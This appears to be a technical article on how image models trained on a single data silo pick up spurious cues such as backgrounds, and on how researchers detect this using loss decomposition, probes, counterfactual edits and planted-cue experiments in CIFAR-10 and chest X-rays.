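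Alice's model can't learn to recognise silos, because all its training pictures come from the same one. The problem arises mainly when her model is compared with one trained on all the silos. If label frequencies differ between silos, the model trained on all of them can gain accuracy by recognising which silo a picture comes from. The gap between the two models then overstates how much accuracy Alice lost by training alone. A hospital that trains alone can still have a smaller version of the problem if its wards or scanners serve patients with different rates of disease.

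### Splitting the loss of an isolated model

Zeng and colleagues offer a way to separate what a model loses at home from what it loses by moving. They measure loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Let wᵢ be the model trained on silo i, and Lⱼ(wᵢ) its average loss on silo j. Because the pooled loss L is the size-weighted average of the losses in the silos,

L(wᵢ) = Lᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) · [Lⱼ(wᵢ) − Lᵢ(wᵢ)].

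The first term is the local loss, and the second is what the paper calls the distribution shift loss. A federated model w has three terms: the averages of these two over the clients, and the aggregation loss, which is the average of L(w) − L(wᵢ). The aggregation loss measures how much combining the models raises or lowers the loss, so it does not apply to a model used alone.

The same identity holds for error rates. At q = 5%, Alice's model has a local error of 5% and a shift term of ½ × (95% − 5%) = 45%, for a pooled error of 50%. The shape-only model has a local error of 15% and no shift term. Training on Alice's silo alone can reduce only local error, so it produces the model whose local error is 10 points lower, even though its shift term is 45 points higher.

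The shift term measures how much worse a model does on other clients' data, whatever the reason. Zeng and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning "could be a key factor" in it, but in their experiment the term grew as they made the clients' class frequencies less alike, with no planted cue. If the local loss is measured on training examples, a model that has memorised them appears to have a large shift loss even though it would do equally badly on new data from the same client. Measuring every loss on held-out examples avoids this.

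### Other causes of the same fall

Each possible cause of a fall predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Cause | Where the errors occur | On new data from the home silo |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Examples whose cue points to the wrong label, in every silo | The same errors, but fewer of them |
| Classes missing from the silo | The missing classes, which the model assigns to classes it knows | None, since these classes do not occur |
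| Unfamiliar inputs | Inputs unlike those in training, whatever their label | High accuracy |
| Too little data | All kinds of examples, with different errors after training on another sample | Low accuracy too |
| Different labelling rules | Borderline cases or particular labels, often in one direction | High accuracy by the local rules |

For a shortcut, the pattern can be written as a formula. Let g be the cue agreement in a silo, a the model's accuracy where the cue is right, and b its accuracy where the cue is wrong. Its accuracy in the silo is then ga + (1 − g)b. If a and b are the same in both silos, the fall from Alice's silo to Bob's is

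(g(Alice) − g(Bob)) · (a − b).

Alice's model has a = 100% and b = 0%, so its accuracy falls by as much as cue agreement does. A model that relied only partly on the background, with a = 95% and b = 75%, would lose 18 points of accuracy at q = 5%. Other causes of a fall in accuracy lower a or b themselves. A strong shortcut can also push accuracy below chance, as Alice's does in Bob's silo, whereas unfamiliar inputs or too little data would normally bring accuracy closer to chance.

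**Missing classes** limit accuracy regardless of the cues a model uses. If a fifth of the pool belongs to classes absent from Alice's training data, her model cannot score above 80%, even if it recognises every other class by shape. A table of true against predicted classes shows this. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) examined such tables for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and found that client models often classified images from missing and rare classes as common ones.

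**Unfamiliar inputs.** Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish correlation shift, where a familiar feature has a different relation to the label, from diversity shift, where a feature occurs in only one of the two datasets. They measure both over the features z that do not determine the label. For features with separate values, such as forest and shore, the two measures are

D(div) = ½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₂(z)|, over values found in only one dataset, and

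D(cor) = ½ Σ √(P₁(z) · P₂(z)) · Σ |P₁(y | z) − P₂(y | z)|, where the outer sum runs over the values of z found in both distributions and the inner sum runs over the labels y.

In the two-silo example with q = 5%, half of each person's pictures show forest and half show the shore. The diversity shift is therefore 0 and the correlation shift is 0.90, which equals the drop in accuracy of Alice's model from her silo to Bob's. If Bob worked only in a desert, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

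A desert might harm the accuracy of Alice's model less than the shore does. If sand had no effect on the model's predictions, the model would rely only on shape and be right 85% of the time. A real network might instead treat sand as a kind of shore. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), whose experiments include images of skin cancer, did find that unfamiliar inputs can reduce a model's reliance on cues. The effects of unfamiliar inputs and shortcuts therefore don't necessarily add up.

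Ye and colleagues estimate that diversity shift makes up most of the difference between locations in Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs, and between hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. Much of the fall in accuracy on these datasets may therefore come from unfamiliar images. Shortcuts may also contribute, since a model that relies on a familiar background can fail when that background is absent. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also found subsets of both datasets on which models with higher home accuracy tended to have lower outside accuracy.

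A model trained on Alice's silo may do badly on the pooled test data because the silo has too few examples. A comparison with a second model, trained on the same number of examples drawn from all the silos, can test this. If the second model does equally badly, the small sample is enough to explain the result. If it does better, the composition of Alice's silo also matters, though not necessarily because of a cue. The two causes overlap, since a model trained on a small silo is more likely to rely on a cue.

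Accuracy can fall on pooled test data when silos label their data by different rules. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this "annotation shift", a change in how the people or programs that label the data define the classes. A model can then apply its own hospital's definition perfectly and still be scored as wrong on data from other hospitals. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), Cohen, Hashir and colleagues argue that this is a main reason chest X-ray models transfer badly. Models trained on one dataset recognised an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs well in others, but results for "infiltration", a vaguer term, were inverted between an American and a Spanish dataset. They reason that a change in the images alone should not leave performance on over half the findings intact while the rest vary so much.

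There is also direct evidence of disagreement over labels. When other readers relabelled images from the American dataset, the F1 score for agreement with its positive pneumonia labels was as low as 10%, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Still, uneven transfer across findings does not rule out shortcuts, because a hospital's data may contain a strong cue for one disease and none for another. A more decisive test would have the same readers relabel both silos by one rule, which would remove most of a fall in accuracy caused by labelling but not one caused by a shortcut.

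If a disease is more or less common among new patients, a decision threshold chosen at the original site may no longer suit them. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, so the outputs alone may not reveal which has happened.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found several of these causes at once. They trained seven networks on each of four chest X-ray datasets and set each model's thresholds using data from its training dataset. On the other datasets, most models caught nearly all the patients with a disease but also flagged many without it, which suggests the thresholds were unsuitable. AUC, which does not depend on thresholds, often fell too, so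 thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. One network trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset had an AUC of 0.848 on CheXpert and 0.561 on data from a Boston hospital. Another model could tell the four datasets apart almost perfectly, and two radiologists disputed many of the labels they checked.

A test silo can also be easier than the training silo. A different network trained on CheXpert scored 0.816 on CheXpert test data but 0.880 on PadChest, the Spanish dataset. The same type of network trained on PadChest scored 0.943 there, so the CheXpert model was still well behind. Comparing both models on the same test data removes the difference in difficulty, but part of the PadChest model's lead may come from cues specific to PadChest.

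## How can one tell that a model relies on a cue?

The strongest evidence that a model relies on a cue comes from changing the cue in an input, leaving the object alone, and seeing whether the model's output changes. This test requires already knowing what the cue is, so weaker measures are useful for finding candidates. A correlation in the training data cannot prove that a model relies on a cue, because the model may not have learned to use it. Low accuracy on other silos' data is not proof either, since several other faults have the same effect.

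### Correlations in the data

Németh and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation between the label Y and an attribute A, such as the background, by

2 · I(Y; A) / (H(Y) + H(A)).

Here the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information I(Y; A) is how much knowing the attribute reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 when the label and attribute are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Németh and colleagues average the scores of the individual silos and also compute one score for the union of all the silos.

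In Alice's silo, half the pictures show birds and half have a forest background, so the label and the background each have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the background leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label, which gives a score of 0.71. Bob's silo has a cue agreement of 5% but also scores 0.71, because shore predicts a bird there as reliably as forest does in Alice's. The two correlations run in opposite directions, so they cancel out when the silos are combined.

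| Cue agreement in Bob's silo (q) | Alice's score | Bob's score | Client average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same client average, although Alice's shortcut raises accuracy on the pool in one case and sharply lowers it in the other. A silo's score doesn't depend on the direction of the link between cue and label, so the average is useful only when read with the union score. In isolated training, a high average with a low union score is the warning sign.

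The union can also contain a link that no silo has. Suppose 90% of Alice's pictures show birds and 90% show forest, both figures are 10% for Bob, and birds and forest are unrelated within each silo. Each silo then scores 0, but the union scores 0.32, because a forest picture is probably Alice's and most of Alice's pictures show birds. Only a model trained on both silos could exploit this link. Németh and colleagues therefore also measure class imbalance, 1 − H(Y)/log(number of classes), and the same quantity for the attribute. In this example, both would be high in each silo and 0 in the union.

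All these scores require someone to record the attribute for every picture. When there is no such record, each client can estimate the attribute using a method from Németh and colleagues. The client starts from a model that all the clients briefly trained together, then overfits it to its own silo with a loss that favours easy patterns. It treats the examples this model gets right as following the cue and the rest as exceptions. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups, using the class in which they are closest in size. The method assumes the attribute has only two values, and it can misclassify a blurred or mislabelled picture as an exception to the cue.

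Even an exact score measures only how well a cue predicts the label, not whether a model relies on it. In the experiment with stars and moons, location predicted the label equally well for every network, but a convolutional network could not have used it.

### Accuracy across silos and groups

Testing every silo's model on every silo's held-out data gives a table with one row per model and one column per test set. For the two-silo example with q = 5%, it looks like this:

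| Model | Alice's test data | Bob's test data |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 95% | 5% |
| Bob's | 5% | 95% |
| Shape only | 85% | 85% |

Each column shows how different models score on the same pictures. An accuracy as low as 5%, far below chance, means that either a cue or the way people assigned the labels reversed between the silos. Accuracies above chance are harder to interpret because the other causes of a drop in accuracy can also produce them.

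The table cannot reveal a cue that works in every silo. At q = 95%, Alice's and Bob's models would both score 95% in every silo, even if they followed the background whenever there was a conflict.

Worst-group accuracy does expose such a cue, since it is 0% for Alice's model at every value of q. But the measure depends on how the groups were chosen. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the groups recorded in standard image datasets do not capture all the spurious correlations, so a model can do well on every listed group and still rely on an unlisted cue. A model can also score low without relying on the cue. If Alice's birds on the shore were mostly far away, a model that ignored the background would do badly on them too.

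If groups in a test set differ in age or rate of disease, resampling the test set can make them more comparable. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, drew test sets in which racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. Some of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates then disappeared, so the original gaps had come partly from who was in the test set.

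The groups that matter most often have very few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that when a validation set has two examples from a minority group, an extensive search over training settings may select a model that gets both right by luck. A model that guesses between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 such models does, if they guess independently, is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. In the study's experiments, validation scores consistently overestimated test scores, and for one version of the CelebA portraits they led to the wrong choice of settings.

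A silo's owner may not know the groups. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for exceptions, the examples that disagree with the cue, after training. The network fits the examples that agree with the cue using one general rule but fits each exception separately, so a small disturbance of the input should change its predictions on exceptions more often. Kumar applies one fixed disturbance to every training example and records which predictions change. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The gain suggests that many of these examples were real exceptions, though predictions can change for other reasons.

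### Accuracy plotted against cue agreement

As before, let a and b be a model's accuracy where the cue is right and where it is wrong. The model's overall accuracy, plotted against the cue agreement g, is a straight line with slope a − b, which measures how much the model depends on the cue. Alice's model has accuracy g, so its line is the diagonal. A model that uses only shape has a flat line at 85%.

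One can vary g by resampling an existing test set or by planting the cue in the same pictures at different rates. Planting gives stronger evidence because it keeps the difficulty constant, so any slope must come from the cue. With resampling, a slope may arise only because the exceptions are harder pictures. The plot is also always a straight line, so it adds no information beyond a and b.

The range of g also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested standard training methods on three sets of coloured digits. The link between colour and label was strong and positive in two sets (+90% and +80%) and reversed in the third (−90%). The methods kept high accuracy in the first two sets and did poorly in the third. Testing only the first two would have given little sign that the methods relied on colour,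 and averaging accuracy over all three would have hidden much of the drop in the third.

Some similar-looking plots show the strength of the cue in training on the horizontal axis. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, trained a separate model for each value of p, on data where colour agreed with the label in a share p of cases, and tested it on data where colour agreed in a share 1 − p. At p = 0.98, accuracy had fallen to 14%, while a model using only shape stayed near 85% throughout. Because each point on such a curve belongs to a different model, the curve shows how training responds to a stronger cue, and its slope does not measure any one model's reliance on the cue. A single point can still be informative. A model using only colour would have scored 2% at p = 0.98, so a score of 14% means that the model got 12% to 14% of the examples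 where colour contradicted the label right.

### Do standard test sets contain harmful cues?

Researchers often use public benchmarks to judge whether a model relies on a cue, but recent work disputes whether these benchmarks are suitable. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most leading datasets do not change the correlations enough to penalise a model for using a shortcut. They recommend building future tests around natural interventions, which are outside events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation.

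Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found harmful correlations hidden in the same kind of benchmark. Besides the chest X-rays, they searched several other collections, looking in each for the largest subset on which models with higher home accuracy had clearly lower outside accuracy. The subset made up about half the test examples in CivilComments, 40% and 25% for two hospitals in Camelyon17, and 25% in Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs. The chest X-ray result held when they searched with some families of network and checked with others, although the strength of the correlation changed.

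The two findings are compatible, because a benchmark can contain many examples on which a shortcut does harm and still reward the shortcut on average. The remaining disagreement is over what counts as "spurious". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention the opposing view that a correlation which holds across the aggregate is not spurious, and answer that it can still harm particular groups, such as people whose occupation is unusual for their gender. For silos, the choice between these views depends on whether the model only has to do well on the pooled data or has to work for every silo and group.

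Their search also needs hundreds or thousands of trained models, and it finds examples without identifying a cue. In the wildlife photographs, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others were centred and in daylight. The researchers used language and vision models to describe such differences, but the descriptions were unreliable. Some cues may be impossible to describe, because networks can use features that people do not perceive.

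*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the methods that do best on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance. It advises choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. Many benchmarks also cover one narrow task with a few known cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) instead collected varied questions on which models that take images and text make mistakes attributable to spurious correlations. The best model it tested scored 37.9%. Because these are difficult cases, that score does not estimate how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

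### What a model's features contain

A network turns its input into a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer computes the answer. One test is to try to predict the silo from these features. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, do this as part of a method for splitting a model's error on new data into components. With K silos and C classes, their measure is in essence

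(A₁ + A₂ + … + A_C) / C − 1/K,

where A₁ is the best accuracy with which a classifier can name the silo when it sees only the features of examples from class 1, and so on. Subtracting 1/K removes the part due to guessing.

The two-silo example shows why the calculation treats each class separately. Suppose q = 5% and a model's features record only the background. Half of each person's pictures show forest, so across all pictures the background doesn't indicate which silo a picture came from. Among birds alone, a picture with a forest background is Alice's 95% of the time, so the measure is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* proves that when all classes are equally common, the class-by-class measure is never lower than the overall one.

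A high score for identifying the silo need not involve a cue. Alice's camera might leave a faint pattern on every picture, which would identify her silo perfectly but wouldn't help tell birds from other animals. Features that identify a hospital are therefore a reason to check further for a cue.

To test for a particular cue with a linear probe, researchers freeze the network, replace its last layer with a new one, and train only that layer to predict the cue. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied this method to networks trained to detect disease and found that the networks' features contained considerable information about patients' age, sex and race.

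Glocker and colleagues object to inferring from such results that a model uses a cue. The new layer learns its own weights, which can differ completely from those of the layer it replaced. For example, the diagnosis might depend only on the sum of two features, x₁ + x₂, and the patient's sex on their difference, x₁ − x₂. A probe could then predict the patient's sex perfectly from these features, even though changing the difference without changing the sum has no effect on the diagnosis. A failed probe is more informative, because an original last layer that is also linear could not have extracted the cue from those features either.

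### The argument from mutual information

Tang and colleagues use a more indirect measure to argue that isolated models absorb cues. They estimate how much information a network's features H contain about the whole input X and about the label Y, and interpret the two figures through a bound:

I(H; cue) ≤ I(H; X) − I(X; Y).

The bound comes from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. It rests on two conditions that Tang and colleagues' version does not make explicit as requirements. The cue must be independent of the label, and the features must be sufficient, meaning that they retain everything the input reveals about the label. A short derivation shows where each condition enters:

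I(H; X) ≥ I(H; Y, cue) = I(H; cue) + I(H; Y | cue) ≥ I(H; cue) + I(H; Y).

The first step holds because the features depend on the label and the cue only through the input. The last step holds because the label and the cue are independent. If the features are also sufficient, I(H; Y) equals I(X; Y), and rearranging gives the bound.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on how much of the cue the features can contain, so when I(H; X) is high, the features may contain the cue but don't have to. Suppose each picture consists of ten independent bits: one for the shape, which determines the label, one for the background, and eight for the cloud pattern. Then I(X; Y) is 1 bit.

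| What the features keep | I(H; X) | Ceiling from the bound | Actual I(H; cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape and clouds | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Background only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The features with by far the highest I(H; X) contain no information about the background. The last row violates the bound because its features keep only the background and so are not sufficient. A model with these features relies entirely on a shortcut, so the bound as Tang and colleagues state it can fail where it would matter most. Replacing I(X; Y) with I(H; Y) corrects the bound and makes the ceiling in the last row 1.

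Another problem is that Tang and colleagues assume the cue is independent of the label in the combined data from all silos. In the two-silo example, this is true at q = 5% but not at q = 50% or 95%. Within Alice's silo, the cue and label are not independent at any value of q.

Both I(H; X) and I(H; Y) have to be estimated, which adds further uncertainty. For I(H; X), Tang and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the image from the features, and they treat a smaller reconstruction error as more information. For I(H; Y), they train a classifier on the features. A poor decoder makes I(H; X) look too small, and a poor classifier does the same for I(H; Y). If the estimate of I(H; X) is too low, the calculated ceiling may lie below the true one, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

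Tang and colleagues found that isolated features had a higher I(H; X) and a lower I(H; Y) than features built from several clients' networks (see "What happens when researchers plant a cue in one silo?"). Features with this pattern can carry more information about cues, but the pattern would also appear if isolated networks kept more harmless detail and had learned less about classes that are rare in their silos. Tang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer's features, but it predicted the label, so its accuracy does not measure how much information the features carry about the cue. When researchers plant a cue, they can train a probe to predict it and estimate I(H; cue) without the bound.

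### From containing a cue to using it

One can test whether a model needs information that its features contain by removing that information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* for 24 patient characteristics, 10 findings and 6 image models pretrained on other data, using 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. They predicted each feature from a characteristic such as sex, subtracted the prediction, trained a new linear classifier on the remainder, and measured how much the AUC for the finding fell.

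| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The characteristic that was easiest to read from the features hardly mattered, while a harder one mattered most. The odds ratio between characteristic and finding in the hospital's own data, which was 361 for background and label in Alice's silo, was a better guide. The size of its logarithm explained about half the variation in the falls. The odds ratio can therefore help decide which cues to test first, although this result comes from a single hospital.

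Kim and colleagues remove information only linearly, and a non-linear classifier could still recover sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97. Non-linear removal of five characteristics gave the same order of importance. Because the test retrains the classifier, it can also miss a cue that the original model used. If Alice photographed most of her birds at dawn, a classifier retrained without the background could use the light instead and score as well as before, even though the original model had used the background.

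Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, intervene during training. They trained chest X-ray networks to also predict age, and varied how strongly this additional task pushed the features to retain or discard information about age. They trained 125 networks this way for each dataset. If the networks rely on age as a shortcut, those that retain more information about age should treat old and young patients more unequally.

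The researchers tried this on three versions of the training data. The rank correlation between the networks' error in predicting age and their unfairness was −0.224 in the original data and −0.668 after the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease, so networks that retained more age information were less fair. With the link removed, there was no significant correlation. A probe for age would have given the same result for networks that predicted age equally well, to within about nine years, but their performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when trained on the balanced data and 47% when trained on the biased data.

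The method can also suggest that a suspected cue is not the cause of unfairness. In a model of skin conditions, age was a suspected cue because acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the features contained age, and accuracy varied with age. Varying the amount of age information had no systematic effect on the unfairness, so its cause probably lay elsewhere. The method needs labels for the cue and many rounds of training, and it detects only harm that appears as unequal performance between groups.

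Software that combines many such tests still requires judgement. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors that work on features alone. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of them reported one every time. Only 12 of the detectors could be run on these data, and requiring at least seven of them to agree eliminated the false alarms. However, that rule would also have missed the weakest planted signal, which only five detected. The toolkit defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features once the label is known. By that definition, Kim and colleagues' models could have a shortcut for sex even though removing it changed almost nothing.

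### Changing the cue and keeping the object

The most direct test presents a model with two versions of the same input that differ only in the cue. If f is the model's score, its reliance on the cue for that input is

f(object, cue 1) − f(object, cue 2).

For Alice's model, replacing forest with shore behind the same animal changes the log-odds of "bird" by 2 × 2.94 = 5.88 and reverses every answer. The shape-only model's score does not change. It is worth recording the score as well as the answer, because a model can rely on the background without ever changing its answer. With a weight of 1.73 on shape and 1 on background, for example, a model would give the same answer in both settings, but its confidence in a bird would drop from 94% to 67% when shore replaced forest.

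Researchers can swap a cue for a conflicting one, remove it, or add it where it was missing, and these tests may give different results. A swap shows whether the cue or the object has more influence on the model's prediction. Alice's model follows the background after every swap, even though it has also learned something about shape. If the background gave no evidence either way, the model would rely on shape and be right 85% of the time.

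The choice of test can affect which cue a model appears to rely on. Researchers had widely believed that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour separately, rather than forcing a choice between cues, and measured the effect on performance. The networks relied mainly on local shape. The pattern varied by field, with medical imaging models relying more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

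In *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning* (2024), Naumova, Devos and colleagues divided chest X-rays at random among four clients and added a small red emoji to every image of an enlarged heart in one client's silo. A model trained on that silo alone reached a balanced accuracy of 100% (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) on test images with the same pattern. On the other clients' images, which had no emoji, it scored 50%, no better than guessing. Because the division was random, the emoji was the only systematic difference between that silo's images and the others.

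Their second experiment is less clear-cut. They imitated a realistic cue by replacing one silo's images of fluid around the lungs with X-rays that showed a chest drain, a tube doctors use to remove the fluid. The local model scored 73.22% on data with this pattern and 50.37% on the other clients' data. But the replacement images also came from different patients, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the drain.

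Sensitivity to an edit does not prove a shortcut, because the edit itself can have side effects. Cutting an animal out and pasting it onto a beach can leave sharp edges, and covering a mark with a grey patch creates an input unlike any in training. Nagarajan and colleagues confused networks with a brighter line, even though the networks had never learned to associate the line with a class. Two checks help distinguish a shortcut from such side effects. A comparable edit that preserves the cue's meaning, such as moving the animal from one forest to another, should have little effect. The edit that changes the cue should push predictions towards the class that the new cue accompanied in training.

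### Heatmaps and other explanations

Heatmaps are easier to produce because they need neither a suspected cue nor edited images. Methods such as Grad-CAM colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. A bright patch over a hospital's logo is a good reason to investigate. But Naumova and colleagues point out that such maps do not show why a region matters or how much. If the patch covers a bird's outline, the model could be relying on the bird or on the leaves around it, and a cue such as overall brightness has no location to highlight. Editing the highlighted region and measuring the change in the model's score would show why the region matters and how much.

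Naumova and colleagues use a different kind of explanation, based on a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, or prototypes. Each client learns one set of prototypes from its own silo and receives a shared set from training with the others. It then checks which part of its own images each set matches best. In the silo with the emoji, the local prototypes matched the emoji and the shared ones matched the heart, so the client could see the problem without looking at anyone else's data. Reliance on the drains was harder to detect because they drew the shared prototypes away from the lower lungs, where the fluid collects, so the shared set was no longer a reliable standard. The comparison also requires someone to recognise which region makes medical sense.

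More ambitious methods try to break a network's features down into concepts that people can understand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reviews one such method, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features as a large set of concepts, only a few of which are active at once. It has shown promise when data are scarce or corrupted and the cue is simple, but it often finds nothing on data unlike the training data.

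## What happens when researchers plant a cue in one silo?

When researchers plant a cue, they know what it is, which silos contain it and how often it agrees with the label. Tang and colleagues planted cues to test whether a model trained on one silo fits that silo's spurious correlations. They split CIFAR-10 into five silos, added coloured shapes to images in some silos, and trained a separate model on each.

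The models trained on pictures with shapes did worse on clean test pictures than the other models. But the other models also did badly, and the way the researchers divided the data may explain much of that.

### How a Dirichlet split creates unequal silos

CIFAR-10 is a single dataset, so researchers need a rule for dividing it into silos. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which randomly splits a whole into shares. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws a set of class shares for each client and fills the client's silo to match. The concentration parameter, α, controls how even the shares are. When α is very large, every client has the same mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, each client has pictures of only one class.

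*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) describes another version, which divides the pictures in each class among the clients one class at a time, so the silos also differ in size. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class. With five clients, the chance that a given client receives fewer than 50 pictures of a given class is about 15% when α = 0.5 and about 53% when α = 0.1.

The same α can mean different things in different papers. If each of K classes has the parameter a, the average chance that two random pictures from one client show the same class is

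(a + 1) / (Ka + 1).

With ten classes in equal shares, this chance would be 10%. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) sets a equal to α, so α = 0.5 gives 25%. The 2019 paper divides α equally among the classes, so the same α gives a = 0.05 and a chance of 70%. *Rethinking LoRA* describes α = 0.5 as severe class imbalance, but it is the mildest of the three settings that Tang and colleagues use (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5).

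A Dirichlet split divides pictures among clients using only their class labels, so apart from chance variation, sky is as common in one client's aeroplane pictures as in another's. Label skew can still make a background more predictive of the label in one silo. A client with many aeroplanes and frogs but hardly any birds could learn that sky means "aeroplane", and its model would then mislabel birds. But a model that relied on shape would also mislabel any class missing from its silo, so low accuracy on such a split is weak evidence of a shortcut.

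### Planted shapes in CIFAR-10

The planted shapes add a cue that differs between silos by design. Tang and colleagues assigned one shape to each of the ten classes and drew it on the pictures in a random colour, so the shape indicated the class but the colour did not. Each shape was 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 picture. They call these data "backdoored", a term from research on attacks in which someone hides a trigger in the training data.

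Two of the five clients had pictures with shapes and three had clean ones. Each client trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, for 200 passes through its own data. The researchers then measured accuracy on each client's own data and on the full test set, which had no shapes.

| Client | Local accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the clean global test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, client 1 | 100.0 | 32.6 |
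| Shapes, client 2 | 100.0 | 27.1 |
| Clean, client 1 | 99.7 | 41.2 |
| Clean, client 2 | 99.9 | 42.3 |
| Clean, client 3 | 100.0 | 38.4 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the clients with shapes had lower global accuracy because they had fitted the planted cue. As the researchers predicted, these clients scored lower on average, at 29.9% compared with 40.6% for the clean clients. The weaker of the two clients with shapes scored 11 to 15 points below the clean clients, and the stronger one scored 6 to 10 points below.

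However, the clean clients also lost about 59 points between the local and global tests, compared with 70 points for the clients with shapes, so most of the fall occurred without any planted cue. Label skew and small silos are likely causes. The local scores probably also exaggerate the fall, because accuracy this close to 100% on CIFAR-10 suggests that the researchers tested on the training pictures.

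Even the 11-point gap may not be entirely due to the shapes. The five clients had different pictures and mixes of classes, and the clean clients' scores varied by 4 points. If the clients with shapes happened to have fewer classes, they would have scored lower anyway.

Researchers would get a better comparison by training the same client's model several times, changing one thing at a time, and testing every version on the same clean pictures.

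| Training data | What a fall from the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures from all the clients | |
| A smaller sample of these, the size of one silo | Too little data |
| The client's own pictures, clean | Label skew |
| The same pictures with shapes assigned at random | The shapes covering part of each picture, and their absence at test time |
| The same pictures with shapes matched to the classes | The link between shape and label |

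Tang and colleagues report results only for clean pictures and for matched shapes, and those results come from different clients. The version with random shapes is important because clean pictures are unfamiliar to a model trained only on pictures with shapes, and that alone can lower accuracy, as the brightened line did.

The scores also suggest that the models learned something about the objects, not just the shapes. A model that relied only on the shapes would be right about 10% of the time on test pictures without them, but the two models scored 27.1% and 32.6%. Because the test removed the shapes, it could not show whether a model would follow the shape or the object when the two disagreed. A picture of a truck with the shape for "frog" would test that.

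Naumova and colleagues' experiment with the red emoji avoided the problem of label skew, because they divided the X-rays among their clients at random.

### What the layers retained

At seven points in a ResNet-18, Tang and colleagues also compared the features of isolated networks with those of a fused network, which combines blocks of layers trained by different clients. At each point they estimated I(H; X), the information the features H contain about the picture X, and I(H; Y), the information they contain about the label Y. They also measured how well a new linear classifier could predict the label from the features. They took these measurements for all three values of α, first with clean data and then with shapes in one of the five silos.

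With clean data, isolated features contained more information about the picture and less about the label than fused features did. The information about the label fell further as the split became more uneven. In the later layers, a linear classifier separated the classes better with fused features.

In their slides, the researchers describe better features as those with more information about the label and less about the picture. They see the clean-data results as evidence that isolated networks fit spurious features. But label skew is at least as plausible an explanation for the effect of α, because lowering α makes the class mixes more uneven without planting any cue.

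The new linear classifiers' scores also suggest that label skew mattered. These classifiers scored roughly 50% to 85% on the test data, while the clean isolated models in the accuracy experiment scored about 40% with their own final layers. If the new classifiers trained on a more even mix of classes, some of the isolated models' errors may have come from their final layers favouring the client's common classes rather than from missing information in the features.

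With shapes planted in one silo, isolated features again contained much less information about the label than fused features did. But Tang and colleagues report that the shapes also reduced information about the picture, I(H; X). This is awkward for their interpretation of high I(H; X) as a warning sign of spurious features, because the shapes were a spurious feature.

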